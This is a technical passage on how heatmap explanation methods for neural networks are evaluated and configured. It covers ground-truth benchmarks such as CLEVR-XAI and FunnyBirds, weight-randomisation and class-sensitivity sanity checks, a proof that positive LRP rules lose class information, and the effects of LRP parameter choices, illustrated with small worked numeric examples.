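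Each of 39,761 simple questions was about one object, for example what material a tiny cyan sphere was made of. The correct explanation was the set of pixels showing that object, called its mask. Another 100,000 questions could involve several objects, for example by requiring comparisons. It is less clear which objects matter to these questions, so Arras and colleagues made several masks for each. The strictest mask contained only objects that had to be identified uniquely to answer the question. Broader masks also included objects selected at other steps in working out the answer.

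The model was a Relation Network, in which convolutional layers process the image, an LSTM reads the question, and fully connected layers combine the question with pairs of image locations. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the comparison used only those answers. Arras and colleagues scored each heatmap in two ways:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{relevance inside the mask}}{\text{total relevance}}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{\text{mask pixels among the top } K}{K},$$

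where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose a mask has two pixels with relevances of 6 and 1, and the other pixels have 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest relevances are 6 and 2, and only one of them is inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 1/2.

The table gives average scores for simple questions. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer.

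| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, objects over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0, with zᴮ at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

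LRP performed best with the combination of rules that DTD recommends. Using the zᴮ-rule for the pixels raised the mass accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. Replacing α1β0 with the ε-rule in the last three layers made little difference or lowered the scores slightly, and using the ε-rule throughout gave very poor results. Merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers did not improve the results. On the complex questions, the DTD combination still had a mass accuracy of 0.82 with the strictest mask.

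This is not an exact test of DTD. The network's last convolutional layer normalises its activations after the ReLU, so the layer above can receive negative inputs, for which α1β0 and the original z⁺-rule differ. Arras and colleagues also trained the network without restricting its biases, and they suggested testing a network that meets DTD's conditions.

LRP's advantage over the gradient depended partly on the size of the object. Its mass accuracy was 0.36 higher across all simple questions, but only 0.09 higher for objects of more than 1,000 pixels. LRP's mass accuracy also rose with the network's confidence, reaching 0.90 when the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999. Some relevance outside the mask may therefore reflect the network's real uncertainty about which object the question meant.

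Arras and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the same benchmark they used to score it. This gave every method a fair chance, but the scores give little indication of how a method performs without such tuning. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its reference image and 0.27 with a black one. Someone explaining a photograph has no ground-truth mask to check which reference is better.

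The masks also rest on the assumption that the network uses only the pixels inside them, but it may use others too. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for questions about an object's colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. But Arras and colleagues acknowledge that an object's shadow could help to identify its shape. The grey surface could even act as a suppressor. It contains no information about an object's colour, but a network could use it to correct for lighting that varies between images. The benchmark would count relevance there as an error, although the heatmap would be faithful.

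A high score also doesn't show that an explanation depends on the answer being explained. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment and found that the α1β0 heatmaps for a wrong answer were almost the same as those for the right one.

### Shapes and removable parts

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses a simpler task, in which networks distinguish filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the study treats the pixels of each shape as the correct explanation and any relevance on the background as an error. This test has the same weakness as the CLEVR masks, because a background that contains no information about the class can still help a network separate the shape from the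 clutter.

The study used the shapes mainly to check other tests of explanations. It measured how closely several test scores agreed with the known answers across ten explanation methods, not including LRP. Average Drop, a widely used test that multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures the loss of confidence, agreed least. A heatmap of all 1s gets a perfect Average Drop because it leaves the image unchanged. ROAD agreed more closely, and a score that combined it with measures of the heatmap's size and stability agreed best.

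FunnyBirds, the set of bird pictures with removable body parts by Hesse and colleagues, relies less on assumptions about what the network learned. Specific parts determine each bird's class. In the notation of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the importance of part $j$ is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the picture without that part. If a score of 10 falls to 4 without the beak, to 7 without the wings and stays at 10 without the tail, their importances are 6, 3 and 0. One component of the FunnyBirds score is the correlation between these numbers and the relevance that an explanation gives to each part. The others test whether the explanation captures the parts that the prediction needs, and whether it highlights the right parts when the class being explained changes.

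This ground truth describes the network itself, including any shortcut it has learned, and the altered pictures are still rendered without holes. In the suppressor example, the same formula gives (3, −1), which agrees with the model-centred view. But the method removes only one part at a time, so if either the beak or the wings alone were enough for the full score, both would have an importance of zero.

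Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. Earlier benchmarks for tables usually gave each feature one fixed importance for the whole data set, which is a poor reference for explaining a single prediction. Their framework measures importance separately for each input. The nine methods they tested had significant limitations, but all nine treat the model as a black box, so the results don't cover DTD or LRP.

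### How the scoring rule can decide the ranking

Even when everyone accepts a mask, the choice of score can determine which heatmap ranks higher. Suppose the mask is a filled square of 10 by 10 pixels. One heatmap spreads its relevance evenly over the 36 pixels of the square's outline, and another spreads it evenly over the whole square and a one-pixel border around it, 144 pixels in total. Cosine similarity, the score used for the shapes, treats the pixel values of the heatmap and the mask as two vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the mask by the number in at least one of them.

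| Heatmap | Mass accuracy | Cosine similarity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the square | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Square and border | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The outline scores higher on mass accuracy but lower on cosine similarity and IoU. A network could well tell squares from circles by their outlines. If it does, a faithful heatmap would score lower on those two measures for leaving out the middle.

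IoU also requires a threshold that separates a heatmap's highlighted pixels from the rest. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured the effect of this threshold using 500 photographs of skin lesions, masks of the lesions, and a network trained to detect melanoma. The methods compared included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses when parts of the image are hidden, and XRAI, which assigns relevance to whole regions.

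| Method | IoU, threshold 0.3 | IoU, threshold 0.7 | Area over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.198 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, because its score stayed the same while the others lost highlighted pixels as the threshold rose. Aksoy therefore recommends the area under the IoU curve from 0.05 to 0.95. This avoids picking one threshold, but it still depends on how the program scales each heatmap to values between 0 and 1. If the pixels of a lesion have relevances around 10 and one pixel elsewhere has 100, only that pixel passes a threshold of 0.3 after scaling. Rank accuracy would hardly change because it uses only the order of the pixels. A better threshold also doesn't make the lesion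 masks a ground truth for the network, which may have relied on the surrounding skin.

Mass accuracy needs no threshold, but it depends on how the program combines the colour channels into one positive value per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways and found that squaring the relevances generally gave the best mass accuracy. Squaring favours heatmaps with a few strong pixels in the right place. If one pixel inside the mask has a relevance of 3 and one outside has 1, the mass accuracy is 0.75 before squaring and 0.9 afterwards. LRP's mass accuracy of 0.85 is therefore not the share of the network's output score that LRP assigned to the object.

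### From a constructed task to another network

The ranking of explanation methods can change from one constructed task to the next. On CLEVR-XAI, α1β0 did well and the ε-rule applied at every layer did very poorly. In the graph networks with planted signals described earlier, the ε-rule found the correct nodes more reliably than the z⁺-rule. The two experiments used different architectures and kinds of data. Results from other kinds of test don't transfer reliably either. Arras and colleagues note that integrated gradients did well on their benchmark, although it had done no better than a random ranking under ROAR.

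A good score therefore shows that a rule can find the planted features in one trained network. A network for medical images may be much deeper, use fainter and more scattered evidence, and depend on suppressors that nobody has identified. Its developers could add an artificial mark to some of the training images of one class, retrain the network and check whether heatmaps highlight the mark. This test would be closer to their application, but it would test the retrained network rather than the original one, and an artificial mark is probably easier to find than the evidence the original network uses.

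## Testing whether the explanation depends on upper layers and class

A heatmap can highlight the right object even if it doesn't depend on the upper layers, which turn detected features into an answer. Two tests check for this fault without needing a ground-truth mask. One replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other compares the heatmaps for two classes, using the same network and input.

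### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first test. In its cascading version, the experimenter resets the top layer to random weights and computes a new heatmap, then resets the next layer as well, and continues down to the bottom. In the independent version, the experimenter resets one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, to find which layers the heatmap depends on.

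They applied the test to Inception v3, a large image classifier, and to smaller networks. The heatmaps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly did, even when every layer was random. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own version, these heatmaps were still insensitive to randomising the top layer.

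Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, although the rank correlation of the signed relevances fell to zero almost immediately. If relevances of (3, −1, 2) turn into (−3, 1, −2), every sign flips, but a heatmap of the absolute values is unchanged. Both methods also multiply by the input, so its shape survives in the heatmap.

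Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model, and its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. An outline around the right object is therefore no evidence that a heatmap depends on the network.

A further test is to train a second network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it has to memorise its training examples and does no better than guessing on new ones. If its heatmaps match those of the network trained on the true labels, the explanation reveals nothing about how the images relate to their labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for the network trained on random labels.

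The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes sensitivity to random weights as a necessary condition for any explanation method. The condition is not sufficient, because a program that drew a new random heatmap each time would also meet it.

### Which rules failed

Sixt and colleagues extended the weight test to DTD and related methods, and added a test in which they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. They used 200 images for each of three networks: a six-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. They measured similarity with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole heatmap, so they also compared the inverted heatmap and kept the higher SSIM.

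DTD, LRP with α = 1 or 2, PatternAttribution (which learns the direction of the signal from data), deconvolution and guided backpropagation all failed. Their heatmaps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, and the heatmaps changed little even after some convolutional layers were randomized. The SSIM between the two classes was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods, including the z-rule, which equals gradient × input in these networks, and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input.

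In one example, Sixt and colleagues gave VGG-16 a photograph of a cat and a dog and used LRP-α1β0 to explain its scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both heatmaps to values between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of absolute differences) was only 0.000371.

They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the fault. Most ImageNet photographs show one kind of object, so users rarely compare explanations for two objects in one picture. Users can also easily blame the network when a heatmap looks odd. In some applications the fault may do little harm. For example, local low-level features may be enough to explain an Alzheimer's diagnosis from a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is no conflicting evidence.

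### Why positive rules lose the class

The z⁺-rule gives each neuron a share of the relevance of every neuron above it. These shares form a matrix $Z$ for each layer, with one column for each upper neuron. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to one if biases receive nothing. The heatmap of a network with $n$ layers is

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R^{(n)}.$$

The vector $R^{(n)}$ holds the score of the explained class and zeros for the other classes. The matrices depend on the weights and activations, which are the same whichever class the user explains. The choice of class therefore affects the explanation only through $R^{(n)}$.

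Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two classes that start with all their relevance on different neurons soon become hard to tell apart:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Total absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.08 |
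| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.016 |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two relevances to a fifth, because it mixes them and has no negative entries to separate them again. If the class scores are 10 and 2, the heatmaps after three layers are (5.04, 4.96) and (0.992, 1.008). These heatmaps differ almost only in their totals, and scaling them for display removes that difference.

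A matrix in which every column is a multiple of the same vector $c$ has rank one. It can be written as $c\gamma^\top$, where $\gamma$ lists the multiples, and applying it to any vector $v$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c.$$

The factor in brackets is a single number, so $v$ can change the size and sign of the result but not its pattern. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices approach a limit, no column of that limit is zero, and no two of its columns are orthogonal. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces vectors inside this cone, and the cone narrows with every layer.

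The condition about orthogonal columns matters for convolutional networks. If a layer passes each neuron's relevance to one neuron below, its columns are orthogonal and the classes stay distinguishable. A 1×1 convolution combines the channels at each image position without mixing positions, so relevance converges only within each position. Larger convolutions also mix neighbouring positions, though more slowly than fully connected layers. The last layers of ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3×3 convolutions can spread relevance across the whole image.

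Rules with negative entries can behave differently. The matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere also has columns that add up to one, but three layers turn (1, 0) into (4.5, −3.5) and (0, 1) into (−3.5, 4.5). The classes move further apart, but the relevances also grow. Sixt and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in the αβ-rule, which avoided convergence only at high values of α and β and then gave noisy heatmaps. DeepLIFT avoids convergence by letting positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

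The theorem does not cover every failure. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the gradient at every layer, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues had only arguments that were partly empirical.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how closely the relevance vectors converge in practice. They replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 if they point the same way. In the two-neuron example, the cosine reached 0.9999 after three layers. It was generally at least 0.99 for methods other than the z-rule and DeepLIFT. For LRP-α1β0, the median was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

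In convolutional layers, they calculated this cosine separately at each image position. A value near 1 therefore shows that the mix of channels at a position is fixed, but the upper layers could still shift relevance from one position to another. The SSIM comparisons of complete heatmaps are better evidence that this hardly happened with the z⁺-rule.

### The CLEVR dispute

The CLEVR-XAI results seemed to contradict this, because LRP-α1β0 put most of the relevance on the right objects. Arras and colleagues therefore doubted that the problem arose in their network, and suggested that it might dominate only in networks with very many layers. The result for the six-layer network counts against this suggestion, because the Relation Network is deeper, with four convolutional layers followed by seven fully connected ones. However, Arras and colleagues explained only the answer that the network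 predicted, so their scores could not show whether the heatmap depended on that answer.

Sixt and Landgraf trained a comparable Relation Network, which answered 93.47% of the CLEVR questions correctly, against 93.3% for the original. They used LRP-α1β0 to make 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer. They compared these with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question about the same picture. They scaled all heatmaps to values between 0 and 1 and measured the mean absolute difference.

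The differences were small in both comparisons because most of each picture is background. But changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1 as changing the answer did. In the published examples, changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, while changing the answer had no visible effect on the heatmap.

The question affects the heatmap through the forward pass, even if the backward pass loses information about which answer is being explained. The convolutional layers turn the picture into an 8 by 8 grid, and the network forms all 4,096 pairs of grid positions and attaches the LSTM's encoding of the question to each pair. Training adjusts the LSTM and the convolutional layers together, so a question about a cyan sphere produces stronger activations for pairs that include the sphere. The z⁺-rule distributes relevance partly by activation,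 so these stronger activations affect the heatmap.

Suppose the question leads to an activation of 9 for the sphere and 1 for a cube, and both have the same positive weights to the next layer. The z⁺-rule then gives 90% of the relevance to the sphere, whether the user is explaining the answer "metal" or "rubber".

The two groups' results are compatible. Arras and colleagues showed that the heatmaps highlight the object in question, and Sixt and Landgraf showed that they reveal very little about why the network gave one answer rather than another. Sixt and Landgraf also point out that if a developer retrained only the final layers for a new task, the heatmaps would stay the same and could not explain the new model.

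The CLEVR comparison is less conclusive than the one using the photograph of the cat and the dog, though. The evidence about the sphere's material has to come from the sphere, so even a faithful method should highlight the sphere for both "metal" and "rubber". It might highlight different parts of it, such as the reflections, but nobody knows how different the two heatmaps should be. In the photograph, the evidence for "cat" and the evidence for "dog" should be mostly in different places.

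### What random weights leave unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the weight test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The six authors include all five who introduced DTD. They agree that an explanation should change when the model's weights and predictions change, but they object to ranking explanation methods by the size of the change.

They began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. On ResNet-50 and two other networks, explanations from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less under randomisation than those from the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. But the same methods did much better in a removal test that replaced the most relevant regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from blurred copies.

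This conflict does not refute Sixt and colleagues, because a heatmap that highlights the one main object in a photograph will do well in a removal test even if it would highlight the same object for every other class.

Binder and colleagues then show why some similarity should remain after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful heatmap gives that feature no relevance before or after randomisation. In VGG-16 they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. Grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant, while a flagstick and the outline of a fish remained relevant.

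Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, those in one group are ten times as large, and each activation is multiplied by a random weight with an average of zero. If the large activations contribute positively to a neuron's sum, the small ones contribute more in only about 3% of cases. With a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, this rises to 25%. Both figures follow from a theorem in the paper about the forward pass, so they do not depend on any explanation method.

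Residual networks such as ResNet preserve even more, because skip connections copy activations past some of the layers. If a skip connection contributes 9 to an activation of 10, and randomisation changes the remaining 1 to −1, the activation only falls to 8. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The part of the LRP heatmap that came through the random weights changed a lot, but the larger part, which came through the skip connection, hardly changed, so the whole heatmap looked much the same. This is the correct result, because the network's output had also changed little.

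These arguments justify some similarity between the heatmaps for two classes, but not near-identical heatmaps. The class test leaves all weights and activations unchanged, and the cat and dog scores use different weights in the last layer. Two similar dog breeds may share most of their evidence, so an image with two clearly separate objects makes the best test.

### Noise and the choice of similarity measure

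Binder and colleagues also question the measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two factors. The first compares their means and is 1 if these are equal. The second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) + C}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + C}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance and $C$ a small constant. Unrelated noise patterns have a covariance near zero, so their SSIM is also near zero, which counts as an excellent result in the weight test.

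Suppose part of a heatmap stays the same after randomisation, but both versions also contain independent noise with three times the variance of that part. If the means are equal and the constant is negligible, the SSIM is 0.25, whereas without the noise it would be 1. The noisier method therefore appears less similar, although the part that doesn't depend on the weights is the same. Gradients of deep ReLU networks vary almost like noise, which helps explain why gradient-based methods do well in this test.

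This objection applies to methods that pass. Noise can hide a lack of dependence on the weights, but it cannot bring the SSIM close to 1, so it does not explain why the z⁺-rule fails.

Other choices in the test can also make a method fail. Binder and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passed the cascading test once the comparison accounted for signs. They also cite *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which found that some methods had failed because of the task rather than because they ignored the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascading test on an image transformer. When it randomised the classification layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation, so the choice of measure still affects how sensitive a method appears.

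Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on the explanation. They also suggest comparing only the features to which the lower layers respond, or removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They concede that such repairs are hard to define formally or have to be adapted to each architecture. They also mention randomising from the bottom upwards, which would destroy the strong activations that otherwise survive.

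Later work has not settled how to interpret a failed test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps from modified backward rules represent the input information that the network uses, and should not be read as scores for the inputs. This would help explain why such heatmaps have exposed spurious correlations. But if the lower layers respond to a watermark and the upper layers do not use it, a heatmap that barely depends on the upper layers could still highlight the watermark. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed failed sanity checks as the typical problem of methods that modify backpropagation, with guided backpropagation as their example.

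### Explaining the difference between two scores

One remedy is to explain why the network scores one class higher than another. The user adds an output neuron that subtracts the second class's score from the first's and starts the backward pass there, so evidence shared by both classes cancels.

Suppose the last hidden layer has activations of 4 for fur, 2 for a cat's face and 1 for a dog's face. The cat score adds the fur and cat-face activations, and the dog score adds the fur and dog-face activations.

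| Score explained with the z-rule | Fur | Cat's face | Dog's face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The first two explanations are mostly about fur, which does not help to distinguish the animals, while the third shows the features that do. But if the layers below use the z⁺-rule, they can undo this improvement. Passing the relevances of the two faces, (2, −1), through the two-neuron matrix three times gives (0.512, 0.488). The total is still 1, but the evidence for the dog has disappeared, and the result looks almost like the earlier heatmaps for a single class.

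Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, subtracts after computing the heatmaps. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, the method computes one heatmap for the chosen class and one for all the other classes together, scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative values to zero. In the three-layer example, the subtraction leaves (0.008, −0.008) before the method zeroes the negative values. This removes the pattern the two heatmaps share and gives the right signs, but the difference is tiny compared with the original relevances. After ten layers it would be about 0.0000001, roughly the size of the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, yet scaling it for display would make it look as clear as before. The scaled difference also no longer adds up to the difference between the scores.

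Contrastive Excitation Backprop, by Zhang and colleagues, instead changes the rule in the final fully connected layer by subtracting a second matrix built from the negated weights. Sixt and colleagues agree that this makes the heatmaps more sensitive to the class, but point out that the layers below still converge. The heatmaps would become insensitive again if the network had more fully connected layers. Keeping negative relevance further down, for example by using the z-rule in all fully connected layers, avoids the convergence in those layers.

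The class test is a weak check on a heatmap made by subtraction, because swapping the two classes always reverses every sign, even if the difference is only rounding error. Removing features is a better check. If the positive relevance is on the cat's face, covering the face should lower the cat score relative to the dog score.

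## Setting the free parameters to enforce chosen properties

Keeping negative relevance in the fully connected layers is one of many choices a user makes when running LRP. The user picks a rule for each layer, which also determines the direction of the root search. Some rules have parameters to set (α, β, γ and ε), and the zᴮ-rule needs the lowest and highest admissible pixel values. The user also decides whether biases receive relevance. None of these settings affects the prediction, so the user can't choose them by comparing the network's accuracy.

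### What each setting does to one neuron

The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i\,(w_i + \gamma w_i^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'} + \gamma w_{i'}^+)}\, R.$$

The ε-rule is the z-rule with an added term in the denominator, which takes the same sign as the sum:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i}{\varepsilon + \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'}}\, R.$$

The αβ-rule shares out relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

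$$R_i = \left(\alpha\, \frac{x_i w_i^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'}^+} - \beta\, \frac{x_i w_i^-}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'}^-}\right) R, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \ \beta \ge 0.$$

The table applies these rules to the neuron from the single-neuron derivation, with input (2, 1, 1), weights (1, −1, 2), bias −1 and relevance 2.

| Setting | Relevances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (the z-rule) | (4/3, −2/3, 4/3) | 2 |
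| γ = 1 | (8/7, −2/7, 8/7) | 2 |
| γ very large, or α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −2, 2) | 2 |
| ε = 1 | (1, −1/2, 1) | 3/2 |
| z-rule with the bias in the denominator | (2, −1, 2) | 3 |

Both γ and β control negative relevance. Under the γ-rule, a small negative contribution receives a small negative relevance, whereas the αβ-rule gives the negative contributions a total of −β times the neuron's relevance, however small they are. If the second weight were −0.01 instead of −1, the neuron would output 2.99. The z-rule would then give the second feature −0.0075, while the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 would give it −2.99. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the αβ-rule is 0/0. If a program replaces that fraction with zero, a neuron with α = 2 passes down twice the relevance it received.

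Samek and colleagues list the αβ-rule as outside the DTD framework except when α = 1 and β = 0. The example shows why, because its relevances (2, −2, 2) correspond to a root at (0, −1, 0). This root is on the plane where the neuron switches off, but no ReLU neuron can output −1.

The ε-rule can be interpreted as a Taylor expansion whose root search stops early. For a neuron without a bias, the expansion point is the input multiplied by ε/(output + ε). If the output is 3 and ε is 1, the search stops at a quarter of the input. The neuron still outputs 0.75 there, and the rule leaves this amount unassigned. Samek and colleagues see the nearer reference point as an advantage because it is more like the actual input. The rule also prevents very large relevances when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, and the neuron has a relevance of 1 to pass on. The z-rule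 assigns them 100 and −99. With ε = 0.9, the ε-rule assigns 10 and −9.9, which add up to only a tenth of the neuron's relevance.

A mistake in the input bounds changes the explanation without any warning, even though the bounds look like facts about the data. With bounds of −1 and 3, the zᴮ-rule gave the example neuron's features relevances of 2/3, 4/9 and 8/9. If the lower bound is 0, each feature gets 2/3. Both sets of relevances add up to 2, so checking the total would not reveal a wrong bound.

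In the last row of the table, including a negative bias in the denominator gives the bias negative relevance, so the features receive 3 although the neuron outputs 2. A developer still designing the network can avoid this issue by leaving out biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) left out biases in two application domains in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little.

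### Conservation and positivity

When total relevance is conserved, users can add up relevances over groups of features. Montavon and colleagues mention showing the result as a pie chart, or comparing the relevance inside an object's bounding box with the relevance outside it. Conservation can be checked by dividing the sum of the relevances by the score, and repeating this after every layer shows where relevance is lost, usually because of bias handling or ε. Multiplying the final heatmap by a constant does not correct the loss from ε, because the rule removes relevance unevenly. With ε = 1, a neuron whose inputs sum to 3 passes on 75% of its relevance, and one whose inputs sum to 0.1 passes on 9%.

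A heatmap's smallest value shows whether the heatmap is positive. Setting β to 0 guarantees positivity for positive inputs, whereas a large γ only approaches it. At γ = 10, the second feature in the example still has a relevance of −0.05. When the network is uncertain, some features may be evidence against its answer. In that case, Montavon and colleagues advise replacing α = 1, β = 0 with α = 2, β = 1 in the hidden layers.

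### Continuity

An explanation method is continuous if nearly identical inputs with nearly identical scores get nearly identical heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues measure violations by the largest change in the heatmap relative to the change in the input:

$$\max_{x \ne x'}\ \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

The numerator adds up the absolute changes in relevance, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs.

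The earlier two-layer network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for positive inputs. Between the points (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are 0.014 apart, the gradient × input relevances jump from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). The ratio of the total change in relevance to the distance between the points is 2.02/0.014, or about 143, and it grows without limit as the points approach each other. The z⁺-rule's relevances change from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), a ratio of about 1.4. They equal $x_1 - x_2/2$ and $x_2/2$ when $x_1 > x_2$, so the ratio is at most $\sqrt{2}$ for any pair of positive points.

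The γ-rule covers the range between them. With γ = 0, it equals gradient × input here. Any γ above zero removes the jump, but a small γ leaves a steep slope. At γ = 0.1, the relevances move from (0.56, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.56), a ratio of 14.

Nobody can search all pairs of photographs for the worst case, so a practical check called average sensitivity adds a little random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting change in the heatmap. This check must be paired with another test, because a heatmap that never changes would get a perfect result.

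### Selectivity and class sensitivity

Montavon and colleagues call an explanation selective if it gives the most relevance to the features that affect the score most, and they test this with pixel-flipping. If heatmaps are too diffuse, they suggest α = 2, β = 1, because a positive β concentrates the relevance on fewer pixels. A larger ε also does this, by removing the relevance of neurons whose weighted inputs have a small sum. Sparseness alone is not evidence of selectivity, since a sparse heatmap can highlight the wrong pixels.

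Class sensitivity depends mostly on how the upper layers treat negative contributions. In the earlier example, the last hidden layer has activations of 4 for fur, 2 for a cat's face and 1 for a dog's face. If each animal's face now counts against the other animal, the cat score is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 and the dog score is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. After dividing each explanation by its total, the z-rule gives (0.80, 0.40, −0.20) for the cat and (1.33, −0.67, 0.33) for the dog, while the z⁺-rule gives (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.80, 0, 0.20). The absolute differences between the two classes sum to 2.13 under the z-rule and 0.67 under the z⁺-rule. Further positive layers below would shrink both sums, as the rank-one result predicts.

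### Implementation invariance

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, require that an explanation be the same for both, and object that LRP and DeepLIFT do not meet this requirement. Gradients meet it because they depend only on the function.

Suppose one network outputs $\max(0, x_1)$, and another has two hidden neurons and computes

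$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

On positive inputs, both networks output $x_1$. At (1, 2), the z⁺-rule gives (1, 0) for the first network. For the second, it passes the whole score to $h_1$, then gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output. This violates another axiom listed by Hesse and colleagues, which requires that a feature receive no relevance if the function does not depend on it. The z-rule gives (1, 0) for both networks because the negative relevance of $h_2$ cancels what $x_2$ receives through $h_1$.

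The second network does compute with $x_2$, so one can defend the z⁺-rule as explaining the computation rather than the function. But a user who reads the heatmap as a list of the inputs the prediction depends on will draw the wrong conclusion.

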